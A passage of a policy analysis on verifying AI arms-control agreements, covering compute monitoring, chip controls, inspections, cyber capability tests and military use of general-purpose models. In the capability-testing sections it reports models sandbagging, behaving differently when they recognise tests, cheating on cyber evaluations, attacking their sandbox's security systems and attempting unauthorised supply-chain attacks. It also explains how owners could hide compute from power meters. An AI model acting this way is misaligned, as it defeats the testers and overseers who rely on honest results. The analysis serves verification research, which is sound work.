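Kimpson and colleagues also simulated eight ways of hiding a run. Only extreme variation in the amount of work per step defeated the method. It hid training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute recordings, but inspectors who watched for a whole day would still catch at least 87 per cent of such runs. In small experiments, this variation also raised the compute needed for an equally good model by 93 to 267 per cent. If the same increase applied to large runs, a 90-day run would take about six to eleven months on the same chips.

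These results come from simulated power readings, and nobody has yet tested the method on a large data centre. Other regular workloads can also trigger the alarm. A large enough battery could smooth out the rhythm entirely, and Colossus 2 already has batteries, though perhaps not nearly enough. In an experiment on real chips, cited by Kimpson and colleagues, Rahman and Tajdari used the chips' own measurements to identify training with 98.2 per cent accuracy. For the hardest workloads, accuracy fell to between 43 and 87 per cent when the operator disguised them. Gargiulo and Kulp reached 97 per cent with a probe around a chip's power cables, and their method withstood many disguises but not all.

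The method is also of little use at a site where some training is allowed, because the permitted training would produce the rhythm too, and inspectors would need to know how much training was taking place.

### How much computing a power meter can miss

A power meter gives only a rough idea of the amount of computing. In their paper on covert compute, Kimpson and colleagues describe the relationship as

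P = r · F + P₀,

where P is power, F is the number of operations per second, r is the energy each operation takes, and P₀ is overhead such as cooling. The inspector measures P and wants to know F, but the owner controls r. Energy per operation depends on the number format, the values the chip multiplies, its voltage and where it stores the data. Many cheap operations can therefore use the same power as a few expensive ones.

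An owner can exploit this by doing the declared work as cheaply as possible and spending the energy it saves on hidden work. The largest amount of hidden work that the energy reading allows, as a share of the machine's capacity, is

β = h · (r_high − r_low) / r_hidden + ΔE / (r_hidden · C).

Here h is the share of the machine's capacity C that the declared work uses, and r_high and r_low are the most and least energy that each declared operation could plausibly take. r_hidden is the energy per hidden operation, and ΔE is the uncertainty about overhead. Suppose declared work fills half the capacity, each declared operation could take one or two units of energy, and a hidden operation takes one. The owner can do the declared work at one unit per operation and hide an equal amount of other work, even if the overhead is known exactly. The hidden work must also fit into the time the declared work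 leaves free.

Measurements on A100 chips gave a worst case of β = 1.16. The figure can exceed 1 because hidden work may use a faster number format than declared work. The owner might not be able to reach this upper bound in practice, but a schedule designed to evade the meter could still hide at least 0.41 of the machine's capacity. The bound fell to 0.059 when inspectors could repeat the declared work under known conditions and the agreement placed other restrictions on the owner.

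On a large site, even 5.9 per cent is enough for a large hidden training run, so a power meter can support the accounts but not replace them. If the same share applied to 100,000 of the chips in the example, the owner could complete a hidden run of 10^26 FLOP in about 200 days. At a site the size of Colossus 2, it would take less than three weeks.

### Re-running samples

Inspectors could check a developer's account of a training run by repeating part of it. The developer saves copies of the weights during training and records which data it used between one copy and the next. An inspector picks two consecutive copies at random and repeats the training from the earlier one, using the recorded data. If the developer told the truth, the result should match the later copy. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes this method, which is known as proof-of-learning.

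Random sampling can detect small amounts of false reporting. Falsifying 0.7 per cent of the recorded chip time at a site the size of Colossus 2 would be enough to hide a run of 10^26 FLOP. About 330 random samples would have a 90 per cent chance of including at least one false entry. But sampling cannot catch a developer who describes a job correctly and exaggerates how long it took. To catch that, inspectors also need to estimate how fast the job should have run, which Baker and colleagues list among the unsolved technical problems.

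Another difficulty is that the same AI computation often gives slightly different results each time. Chips do many calculations in parallel and round the results, so adding numbers in a different order can change the last digits. A cheating owner could blame a mismatch on rounding or hide a message in the variation. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) found that an inspector who knows the relevant settings can exactly reproduce the results of modern inference software, so a check on inference can be a simple pass or fail. A treaty on training runs would also need exact reproduction for training, where thousands of chips exchange results at every step.

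Re-running work normally requires the model, code and data, which are the owner's most valuable secrets. The inspectors would therefore have to use a data centre that both countries trust not to leak them. Scher and Thiergart call this "a tall order", but Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) build one of their main proposals in *Verification for International AI Governance* around such a data centre. They would install simple verification devices in ordinary data centres and send the evidence to a jointly verified one, which would analyse it without revealing the contents.

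### Controls on and beside the chips

Chips could also keep their own records. Some already have secure boot, which lets only approved software start, and Confidential Computing, which protects data from the machine's owner while the chip uses it. Companies buy these features for ordinary cybersecurity, but they might also be able to log a chip's work for inspectors. This would give inspectors more information than any other method, but a government would have to trust a chip that its rival's companies may have designed. Kimpson and colleagues report that the secure monitoring software and connections needed do not exist yet.

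Another proposal is to put a separate secure processor next to each AI chip. The best-known design is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. The processor could save copies of the chip's memory for comparison with the declared work, or control which other chips it can communicate with. A sealed case would destroy the chip if anyone tampered with it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes such a processor that also counts operations and can show that certain ones did not take place. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then add it to existing chips. In the more cautious 2026 assessment, early versions built on commercial security technology are expected soon, but protection strong enough for a treaty is still a research problem.

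A limit on connections would reveal much less about the work. Scher and Thiergart suggest groups of 128 chips with fast links to one another but very slow links to everything else. The slow links can carry the text going in and out of a chatbot, but not the much larger amounts of data that chips exchange during training. Inspectors would need to check the cables but not see any code. A group of 128 chips like those in the example would take 62 years to finish a run of 10^26 FLOP. This seems to be one of the more promising ideas for sites that only run models, but it would not help at sites where training is allowed.

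### Staff, inspectors and intelligence agencies

People who work on a hidden run may report it. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes and interviews the methods closest to ready, because they need no new technology. Their effectiveness depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal those people are. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests anonymous reporting channels and public statements by national leaders that secret AI development is a serious offence even when a superior orders it. Such statements would help most against a rogue company or agency, because few employees would believe them if the leaders had ordered the run.

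Inspectors would need to understand AI well enough to recognise a false explanation. Uppsala University (2026) reports that inspectors at the IAEA and its counterpart for chemical weapons earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI developers may earn $500,000 to $3 million. An agency could therefore struggle to keep the inspectors best at finding violations.

National intelligence agencies would look for violations whether or not a treaty gave them a role. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) gives them a formal one. The United States and China would each run their own verification effort alongside a joint technical body, which would not withhold information from either government. This would help each government judge the evidence for itself, but it would also give its rival's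 intelligence service everything the inspectors learned.

### Separating compliance from secrets

Daley wants to prevent that by requiring a monitoring system to separate evidence of compliance from everything else, which he calls filterability. For example, the secretariat might learn only that a site had no undeclared run above the threshold last month, and not how often the developer ran experiments or whether a defence ministry was a customer. The inspected country could also check what the system collected, kept and passed on, so it would not have to trust the inspectors' promises.

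If filterability worked, inspectors would learn much less, even though AI would remain just as integrated. That would weaken the main reason for placing AI in the dead zone. Daley calls it a conjecture that anyone can make filterability work for leading AI data centres against another state.

The evidence so far is modest. Daley cites recent work on minimal disclosure that measured and reduced information leakage in six narrowly defined verification tasks. This work supports the idea that engineers can measure and reduce leakage. But he says it does not establish filterability for a whole treaty system, in which a rival state could ask repeated questions and combine the answers with information from elsewhere.

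*Agentic Witnessing* (2026) quantifies the leakage from one such system. An AI auditor examines confidential files inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer that even its owner should not be able to look into. The auditor answers a limited number of questions and signs the results, but never releases the files. The limit on questions keeps the leakage to about 80 bits per session, equivalent to 80 yes-or-no answers. A large model's weights contain trillions of bits, so nobody could steal a model this way. But a military secret may be much shorter, such as whether the armed forces use a particular data centre, which is a single bit.

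Companies and governments have begun to try similar methods outside arms control. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, discusses a demonstration by the UK's AI Security Institute, the model developer Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software. It aimed to let each partner take part in a check without showing its private material to the others. These partners wanted the check to succeed, but a treaty system would have to withstand a state trying to defeat it.

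Nuclear inspectors have a similar problem, because they need to confirm that an object is a real warhead without learning its design. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) still describes this as a long-standing challenge, although more than 25 states have joined a partnership to develop methods for verifying disarmament.

### How soon the methods could work

The three main studies of AI verification all reach hopeful conclusions, but with different conditions. Harack and colleagues think states could verify rules for AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. Scher and Thiergart expect most methods to need years of research, but think more physical access could often make up for missing technology. Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every practical problem they identified, but warn that states could probably get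 around the devices on and beside the chips until engineers make substantial progress.

Their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because the field is small. Scher also helped write the Harack study, as did Miles Brundage, who worked with Baker, and Baker helped write both power studies. More independent attempts to defeat these methods would be useful. Daley suggests that the two countries begin joint tests before they negotiate. He cites the scientists who spent two decades developing ideas that negotiators later used in the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Rounds of testing for AI would need to be much shorter.

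Harack and colleagues are less hopeful about AI in mobile devices, especially weapons, where they expect severe political barriers to detailed rules. This is compatible with Hickey's preference for limits on weapons platforms, because those limits would apply to the weapon and not to the AI inside it.

### What a compute count leaves out

Even a correct count of compute may be a poor guide to what a model can do. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability by 90%, a model that once took 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP to train would take 3.1 × 10^25, well below the 10^26 threshold. A hidden cluster of 10,000 chips could train it in 90 days instead of two and a half years. The parties could lower the threshold regularly, but each reduction would bring more sites under inspection and expose more secrets.

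The slow connections that Scher and Thiergart propose are meant to allow inference, so they would not prevent gains from longer reasoning. Daley therefore sees training compute as a useful warning sign for now, and expects the parties to change what they monitor as the technology changes.

Developers might also divide a forbidden run among many sites. Scher and Thiergart worry about data centres with around 5,000 chips, which look too small to matter. Twenty of them would have 100,000 chips in total, enough for the 90-day run in the example if slow connections between them did not delay it. Verifiers would have to add up compute across sites, companies and possibly countries, including small data centres, many of which would have nothing to do with leading AI models.

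The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, also objects to treating AI as a class of weapons that states can count and limit. It argues that the real competition is over inputs such as compute, chip factories and talent. This objection doesn't apply to Daley's case, which monitors one of those inputs without limiting it, but it does apply to any attempt to infer a military purpose from the count.

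Even if every method worked perfectly, the secretariat could not tell from the record whether a developer had trained a commercial chatbot or a system for planning air strikes. It would know that the developer had used 100,000 chips for 90 days and trained one model with 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP, which could describe either. Chemical weapons inspectors can look for sarin, a nerve agent with no civilian use, but AI inspectors would have to judge whether a model's ability is dangerous, as Uppsala University points out.

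The count would also miss most fine-tuning for military use. A week of fine-tuning on 1,000 chips would use about 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP at the same speed, about a four-hundredth of the 10^26 threshold. Kimpson and colleagues simulated data-centre power use and included several small fine-tuning jobs in the normal background that should not set off an alarm.

Baker and colleagues consider rules on what a model can do, including limits on military abilities. Once inspectors had confirmed which model, data and code a developer used, they could run agreed tests on all three. Inspectors could use compute records to help confirm that the developer had submitted the right model, but they would need the tests to determine whether its abilities were military.

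## What tests of cyber-capable models reveal

Inspectors will have to test a trained model to find out whether it has military abilities. Hacking is a useful case because governments and companies tested several models for it in 2026 and published results. These tests give a fairly good idea of what the models can do, but a much poorer one of what their owners want them for.

### Why better models are harder to classify

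Hickey names three factors that affect how easily a rival can classify a trained model. One is generality, or how well the model performs on tasks beyond its training. A system that can only steer a car has few other uses, harmful or not. A general model may be good at both running a military campaign and running a large company, since both take strategic awareness and long-term planning.

A model's knowledge of particular fields also matters, and in some fields that knowledge is risky no matter who owns the model. The 2023 US executive order on AI set a lower reporting threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences than for general-purpose ones. Hickey writes that necessary research in such fields can be hard to distinguish from dangerous work.

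The last factor is that developers can't predict which skills will improve when they train a model with more compute, only that the model will be better overall.

Unlike a general-purpose model, a weapon with narrow abilities can signal a narrow purpose. Hickey's example is Aegis, an American missile-defence system that can stop short- and medium-range missiles but does poorly against longer-range ones. In his account, Vladimir Putin supported a 2009 American plan to deploy it because it would not have been very effective against Russian missiles, and the United States could show that its concern was Iran.

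Developments since 2024 mostly support Hickey's expectation that better models would be harder to classify. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked models' hacking skills since 2023. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, the best models two years earlier could barely complete beginner-level tasks. Anthropic's new model, Claude Mythos Preview, succeeded 73 per cent of the time at expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

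Anthropic reached this level without a specialised military model. Its *System Card* (2026) describes a later model that is the company's best at hacking as well as at coding and office work. Uncertainty about released models has probably fallen, because governments and companies now publish many more test results, but it remains high for models that armed forces test in secret.

### A simulated attack on a company network

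AISI built a simulated company network called The Last Ones to test whether a model could carry out a long attack as well as solve separate puzzles. The goal, according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), is to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database. The model has to explore the network, exploit weaknesses, steal login details, move between computers and reverse-engineer unfamiliar software. AISI divides the attack into 32 steps, grouped into nine milestones, and estimates that it would take a person 20 hours.

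The testers ran each model as an agent. Software ran the model's commands on a computer equipped with standard hacking tools and returned the results, so the model could choose its next command. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes.

In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the whole attack. It averaged 22 steps per attempt, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and a newer version of Mythos Preview. The newer version also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated network with industrial control systems. The earlier version had got stuck in that network's ordinary computer systems.

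| Model | Simulated network | Completed attempts | True success rates that fit the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The Last Ones | 0 of 10 | 0–31% |
| Mythos Preview, earlier version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |

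The last column gives 95 per cent confidence intervals, which are wide because there were only ten attempts. On these figures alone, the two versions of Mythos Preview could be equally good at The Last Ones, although the newer version's success at Cooling Tower suggests a real improvement.

The simulation is easier than a real attack in several ways. The model starts with access to the network, which a real attacker would first have to gain. Nobody defends the network, it lacks common defensive tools, and the model is not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended company networks without human help, but cannot say whether it could attack well-defended ones, which would probably matter most to an armed force.

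OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) provides stronger evidence about well-protected targets. It classifies GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level in cybersecurity. A model qualifies if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on protected targets when given only a general goal.

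Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build attacks from known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. OpenAI was concerned that Astra might have seen these flaws in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious V8 flaws made public more recently. Astra again did much better than its predecessor. In tests led by human experts, Astra broke out of a hardened browser to run commands on the computer, and turned an ordinary user account on a hardened operating system into one with full control.

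This is OpenAI's judgement of its own product, and outsiders can check little of it. The company had some reason to avoid a Critical classification, which requires stronger protections during development and before release. Two days later, it released Astra, which OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) called the most capable model it had broadly deployed. At first, OpenAI planned to let only a small group of testers use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work.

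### Repairing a flaw or exploiting it

During the new test, Astra discovered two previously unknown software flaws and used them in an attack. OpenAI began reporting the flaws to the software's maintainers for repair. An intelligence agency with the same model could have kept the flaws secret and used them against another country, and Astra's test score would have been the same.

Claude Opus 4.6 found crashes in version 147 of the Firefox browser, and version 148 fixed the underlying flaws. Anthropic then gave the crashes to later models and asked them to build attacks. Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026, succeeded in 245 of 250 attempts, although the test environment lacked some of the browser's normal protections. The crashes that helped defenders repair Firefox also gave another model a starting point for attacking it.

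An agreement might try to allow models that find software flaws and restrict those that exploit them. Anthropic's results suggest that models equally good at finding flaws can differ in how well they exploit them. In a test on open-source software, Mythos 5.1 and the less capable Claude Opus 5 each found flaws in about 79 per cent of trials, but Mythos 5.1 took control of what the program did next in 17 cases, compared with four for Opus 5.

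Defenders also need to exploit flaws to learn which ones are serious and whether a repair has worked. OpenAI plans to give more defenders access to Astra's advanced cyber abilities for this work. A model that scores high at exploiting flaws might therefore worry a rival, but a security company and a military hacking unit could both have good reasons to want it.

### One model with two sets of restrictions

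Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 and Claude Fable 5.1 together. The two have identical weights and differ only in their use restrictions. Anyone can use Fable, but Mythos is available only to approved users. eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026) describes these users as certain US organisations.

Fable restricts hacking in two stages. A monitoring tool examines the model's internal activity and flags conversations that seem related to cybersecurity. A separate AI model then helps decide whether to block them. On most interfaces, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers the flagged requests instead. Anthropic's cyber tests triggered these filters throughout, so Fable performed almost exactly like Opus 4.8. A foreign government that tested Fable would therefore be measuring Opus 4.8, and would learn very little about how well Fable can hack without the filters.

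Anthropic can lift some of these restrictions for an approved customer without further training, so a conversion of this kind can be very fast. Fable and Mythos separate the public from approved users rather than civilians from soldiers, but a government could use the same method to give its armed forces an unrestricted version of a civilian model. Mythos 5.1 also powers Claude Security, a product that scans companies' software for flaws and suggests repairs. All three products use the same weights, so an inspector could not tell from the weights which one a customer is using.

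Hickey argues that use restrictions help separate civilian from military uses. In 2024, he also suggested giving vetted researchers versions of models with more dual-use potential, much as Anthropic now does. Restrictions can keep many dangerous users from using a model's abilities, but they reassure a rival state much less, because they apply to customers and not to the developer or a government working with it.

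The US government does not seem to have considered the restrictions sufficient in June 2026. Anthropic had just released an earlier pair, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which also shared one underlying model (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026). Three days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar the company from giving foreigners access to either version (Kahn, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models after U.S. government bars it*, 2026). Anthropic announced on 30 June that the department had lifted the controls (quoted in Willison, 2026).

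Users can also sometimes get around the restrictions. Anthropic considers this extremely difficult for Fable 5.1, but not impossible. OpenAI reports that, not counting its other filters, Astra refuses 91.5 per cent of requests in tests that try to get forbidden hacking help. AISI has developed an automated technique that can defeat the restrictions on the best-defended systems.

Developers could instead leave dangerous material out of the training data, so the weights never contain the knowledge. A test of the weights could then detect the restriction. AISI studied this approach for protein models with public weights and found it effective, but warned that fine-tuning might undo it.

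### A Digital Treaty on Open Skies

Hickey proposes a "Digital Treaty on Open Skies" to reduce uncertainty about other countries' models. Under the original Open Skies Treaty, countries flew unarmed aircraft over one another's territory to collect information about military forces. Under the digital version, countries would examine one another's models using standard tests and red-teaming, in which experts look for dangerous abilities that a fixed set of questions might miss. One advantage Hickey sees is that such tests can measure a model's abilities without exposing how its developer built it.

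Testers would see only the models that the host government gave them, whereas an aircraft could photograph whatever lay below it. Testers would need proof that each model was the one in use, a way to bring out its full abilities, and test questions that its owner had not seen. They would also need access to secret military models. Without that access, the treaty would leave out the most important models.

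Testers could identify a model by a hash of its weights and later check whether a data centre was running the same file. They could also check whether the registered weights reproduced the model's answers exactly. But Fable and Mythos would have the same hash, because their different restrictions are outside the weights. Testers would need to inspect the filters too, or assume that the owner could use the model without them.

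Frequent updates would also make test results outdated. AISI points out that a newer version of the same model can considerably change estimates of what the best models can do, even without a new release. Inspectors would have to decide how much a model could change before it needed retesting.

### How hard testers have to try

A successful test shows that a model has an ability, but a failed test may only show that the tester did not try hard enough. In one set of hacking tasks, AISI limits each model to 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models over time. Under this limit, GPT-5.5 always solved five of the six longest tasks. Without the limit, it also solved the sixth every time. Better software for running a model can also raise its score.

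Suppose that a treaty prohibits models that can complete The Last Ones, and that one country's model completes it in a tenth of its attempts. If the attempts are independent, there is a 35 per cent chance that all ten will fail:

0.9^10 ≈ 0.35.

If a model succeeds in one attempt in ten, inspectors would need 22 attempts to have a 90 per cent chance of seeing at least one success. The same calculation applies to a store of uranium where one container in ten is short. Unlike uranium, however, a model can be trained by its owner to fail certain tests. Researchers call deliberate underperformance sandbagging, and AISI has evaluated ten methods for detecting it. Models can also behave differently when they recognise a test.

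AISI found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, so inspectors would have to read records of what the model did before they accepted a passing score. The host might object, because those records could contain details of an attack.

Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, contrast this with the radiation measurements that distinguished missiles under the INF Treaty. Experts could independently check those measurements against an objective standard. Researchers have tried to infer how a model works from its internal structure, but Fujimoto and Benz conclude that these methods do not yet provide evidence that experts would generally accept.

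Disputes would be even more likely if a treaty covered how a model behaves as well as what it can do. OpenAI gave models very difficult hacking tasks and checked whether they attacked the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, attempted this in 56 per cent of the tests, while OpenAI recorded no attempts by Astra. Later in September, AISI reported that, in simulations, Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through software it relies on, more often than previous OpenAI models did. The tests were different, so the results don't necessarily conflict, but each side in a treaty dispute could cite the test that suited it.

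### Questions that reveal secrets

Hickey warns that testers often cannot tell whether their questions were in a model's training data. OpenAI faced this problem even with its own model, which it could examine freely. A rival government might train a model on questions from an earlier inspection to raise its score or hide an ability. Testers would therefore have to write new questions for each inspection.

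They would also have to decide where to run the tests. If they used the host's computers, the host could record the questions. If they took the model home, they would have a copy of the weights. A data centre that both countries trusted, like the one proposed for checking training runs, would reduce both risks, but no such centre exists yet.

Testing a cyber-capable model can reveal secrets to either side. An undisclosed software flaw makes a good test question because the model is unlikely to have seen it, but using it could reveal the flaw to the host. The model's answers can also be sensitive. If Chinese inspectors had been testing Astra when it discovered the two unknown flaws, they could have left with a working attack on widely used software, even if they had learned nothing about the host's armed forces.

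Testing a cyber-capable model can also cause harm. During a routine AISI evaluation in 2026, AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI later investigated why Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack. If something similar happened during a treaty inspection, a government whose networks were affected might mistake it for a deliberate attack.

Military models would be the hardest to include. Hickey notes that testing a publicly available model generally carries little risk of exposing secrets, because anyone can do it. But results for a military model could reveal which targets its owner can find. If the owner let a rival choose the questions, the owner might also learn from them what the rival was trying to hide.

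A government could leave such a model off the list. Records of large training runs might give an earlier warning of an undeclared model, but not of a fine-tuned version of a declared one.

### Testing with the developer's consent

Governments already test companies' models, under much easier conditions than they would face in verifying a treaty. The UK and US institutes agreed in April 2024 to test advanced models jointly, and later that year they examined OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before their release. An international network of institutes met in Seoul in July 2026 to continue developing common practices. This work gives states experience with tests that a treaty might use.

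Private organisations also test models. METR, a non-profit that measures AI abilities, examined whether Mythos 5.1 could automate AI research. It had access for ten working days and could see the model's reasoning, but it relied mainly on information from Anthropic and earlier reports, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR stated that it did not aim to verify compliance with any specific threshold in Anthropic's policies. A treaty inspector would have to verify compliance with specific thresholds, without being able to rely on information from the developer.

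Companies that invite outside testers usually want to discover dangerous abilities before customers do, whereas a government trying to evade a treaty would want the testers to miss them. The success of voluntary testing shows that such testing is feasible, but it is weak evidence that the same tests could catch a state that cheats.

Western governments can also test many Chinese models without a treaty, because the developers publish the weights. In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, reported that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, trailed the leading closed American models in hacking ability. China has no comparable access to Mythos 5.1. China would therefore learn more about commercial models from a digital Open Skies agreement than the United States would, and American officials might want something in return.

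States could avoid having to establish a model's purpose by making rules about an ability, whoever has it. The INF Treaty similarly banned missiles with conventional as well as nuclear warheads. Two governments could agree, for example, to notify each other about any model that completes The Last Ones. Tests could support such a rule for declared models, because inspectors would only have to confirm that a model had completed the test, not determine its purpose.

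A ban on models with that ability would be harder to maintain. AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, both with public weights, had about the same hacking ability as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Governments might soon have to stop people from using models they had already downloaded. A ban would also deprive both countries of a tool for finding and repairing flaws in their own software.

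## General-purpose models in military software

A test can show that a model is good at hacking or planning, but armed forces rarely use a model by itself. They usually run it inside software that feeds it documents, maps or sensor readings and displays its answers. Hickey rates such software as moderately distinguishable, more so than data and algorithms but less so than military hardware.

### How the user makes a use military

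A general-purpose model can move from civilian to military work without new weights. A shipping company might use one to read thousands of reports every morning, pick out those that mention delays and suggest new routes for its lorries. An army could use the same model to reroute ammunition. If the army gave it intercepted messages instead of supply reports, the model would be doing intelligence analysis. If an officer then asked it to rank the places in those messages by military importance, it would be helping to select targets. Only the data, the instructions and the person reading the answers change between these uses, and a rival can rarely see any of them.

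Hickey therefore writes that whether a system is civilian or military depends on who uses it. An outsider has to infer the purpose from context, which is especially hard online. For example, someone who breaks into a network to watch for attacks can later use the same access to launch one. Hickey mentions two software products, Donovan and AIP, that were being trialled for battlefield assessment and planning in 2024. Fujimoto and Benz describe defence contractors' command software that automatically assigns tasks to drones and proposes kill chains, the steps from finding a target to attacking it. Contractors have also partnered with leading AI companies, so Fujimoto and Benz think general-purpose models will probably become part of such tools.

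Military software is still easier to recognise than an algorithm, because it has to work inside a military organisation. It may connect to classified networks, need security approval and use data that no company has. Some of these features leave public traces, such as contracts and certificates. The medium rating is reasonable for a country that publishes such records, but it seems too high for one that keeps them secret.

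### Claude in the US armed forces

The best-documented case is Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose model, because a lawsuit made much of its military history public. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In March 2025, the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, began using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security users. That July, the department signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million to introduce AI across the organization.

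Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, lists intelligence analysis, modelling and simulation among the military uses in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). An appeals court order, quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), refers more broadly to "various military operations".

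Anthropic loosened the restrictions for these customers. The commercial version of Claude has a monitor that can detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov's monitor only gives each prompt a risk score, which Anthropic cannot see. Anthropic's terms for defence users also prohibited less than its commercial terms. By January 2026, they allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection.

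However, looser restrictions do not prove that the user is military. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, and Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem. A rival that found a version of Claude that answered questions about dangerous diseases could therefore have found a public health tool.

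Approval seems to have been the slow part of the conversion. The department vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it to support top-secret projects. The $200 million was a ceiling for a wider programme, so it is a poor guide to what the adaptation cost. Outsiders could read about the agreement and some of the approvals, but could not see what officers asked the model to do.

### Fine-tuning an open model in China

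Six Chinese researchers adapted an American model for military use with much less paperwork. They published a paper about it in June 2024, and Reuters reported on it that November. Some of them worked at institutes under the Academy of Military Science, the Chinese army's main research body. The team fine-tuned a 13-billion-weight version of Llama, whose weights Meta had released, on about 100,000 records of military dialogue. They called the result ChatBIT and intended it for intelligence work and for answering questions from military decision-makers. They also hoped to extend it to planning and training simulations.

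The amount of computing was probably tiny. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per weight for each token. If the records averaged 1,000 tokens and the researchers used each one once, the total was

6 × 13 × 10^9 weights × 10^8 tokens ≈ 7.8 × 10^18 FLOP.

A single chip with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, running at 40 per cent utilisation, could do this training in about five and a half hours. Collecting the military records was probably harder. Meta had trained the original model on at least a trillion tokens, 10,000 times as many as the conversion used. A treaty threshold of 10^26 FLOP would be about 13 million times too high to catch the conversion.

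Outsiders learned about ChatBIT because its developers published a paper. The paper showed that researchers linked to the Chinese army were interested in such a tool, but not whether the army ever used it. The underlying model was already small and dated by the standards of 2024, so ChatBIT is better evidence of how easy conversion is than of Chinese military strength.

Meta's licence for Llama prohibited military use, but this had no effect because Meta could not see who was running the weights or take them back. A few days after the report, Meta announced that American defence agencies and their contractors could use Llama.

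### What the developer can see

OpenAI has tried to keep more control over military use. In early 2026, it agreed to supply the Pentagon with models that run only in the cloud, behind filters that OpenAI operates. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* says this arrangement will let it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines. The red lines prohibit using the models for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, or high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Inside OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal and the Three Red Lines on Military AI*.

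| Arrangement | Example | What the developer can see | What the developer can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer runs the model in its cloud | OpenAI's Pentagon agreement | Whatever its filters and logs record | Requests that the filters catch |
| Customer runs the model on government systems | Claude Gov | No prompts or risk scores | Nothing already deployed, though it can refuse to supply the next model |
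| Anyone can download the weights | ChatBIT, based on Llama | Nothing, unless users publish their work | Nothing |

Cloud hosting is clearly better for enforcing terms, but OpenAI's claim that it can verify its red lines is somewhat overstated. A filter can recognise a request to steer a drone, but it would have more trouble with a request to list the vehicles in a photograph, because the answer could be used in a traffic survey or a list of targets. Keeping models off the computers inside weapons also doesn't stop a person from copying an answer into a weapon's control system. Amodei, whose company competes with OpenAI, dismissed the filters as "safety theater" in a leaked memo, but neither company's view is independent evidence of how well the filters work.

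A foreign government would also need access to what OpenAI records. Its cloud logs could make detection easier for treaty inspectors, but they would contain the army's questions, which might reveal which bases it was watching or which weapons it was short of. To limit this disclosure, inspectors might receive only a yes-or-no answer, such as whether the filters had detected any attempt to control a weapon. That answer would cover only the work the army chose to do in OpenAI's cloud, and the army could do the rest with an open model on its own computers.

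### The dispute over Anthropic's terms

A company's terms of use can prove little about how the military uses its models, as a 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon shows. But the terms are public, so a rival country might still learn something from them if logs are too sensitive to share.

In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing whether to add Claude to GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February 2026, President Donald Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply chain risk, a label that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive systems.

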